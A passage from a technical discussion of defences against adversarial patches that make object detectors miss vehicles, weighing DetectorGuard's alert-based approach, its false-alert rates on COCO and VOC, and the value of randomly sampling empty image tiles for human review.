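An alert partly solves this problem by sending the image to a person. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, compares the detector's boxes with the output of a separate classifier and raises an alert when they disagree. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) objects that DetectorGuard can only raise the alert, so a human has to step in. That is a serious drawback in a self-driving car, but a much smaller one when analysts review stored images.

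Analysts stop paying attention to alerts when too many are false. In tests by Xiang and colleagues with YOLOR, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 2.4% of clean COCO images and 5.2% of clean VOC images. At those rates, a satellite scene of 400 tiles would produce about 10 to 21 false alerts. Checking each for 20 seconds would take three to seven minutes, which is manageable for one scene but not for hundreds a day.

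Analysts can also inspect a random sample of tiles in which the detector found nothing. Looking at 20 of the 400 would catch a single hidden truck only 5% of the time. But if an adversary used the same patch on 50 trucks, each in a different tile, across many scenes, sampling at the same rate would catch at least one about 92% of the time. Sampling is therefore better for discovering that someone is using a patch than for finding a particular vehicle. Analysts can add the patched images they find directly to the patch detector's training set.
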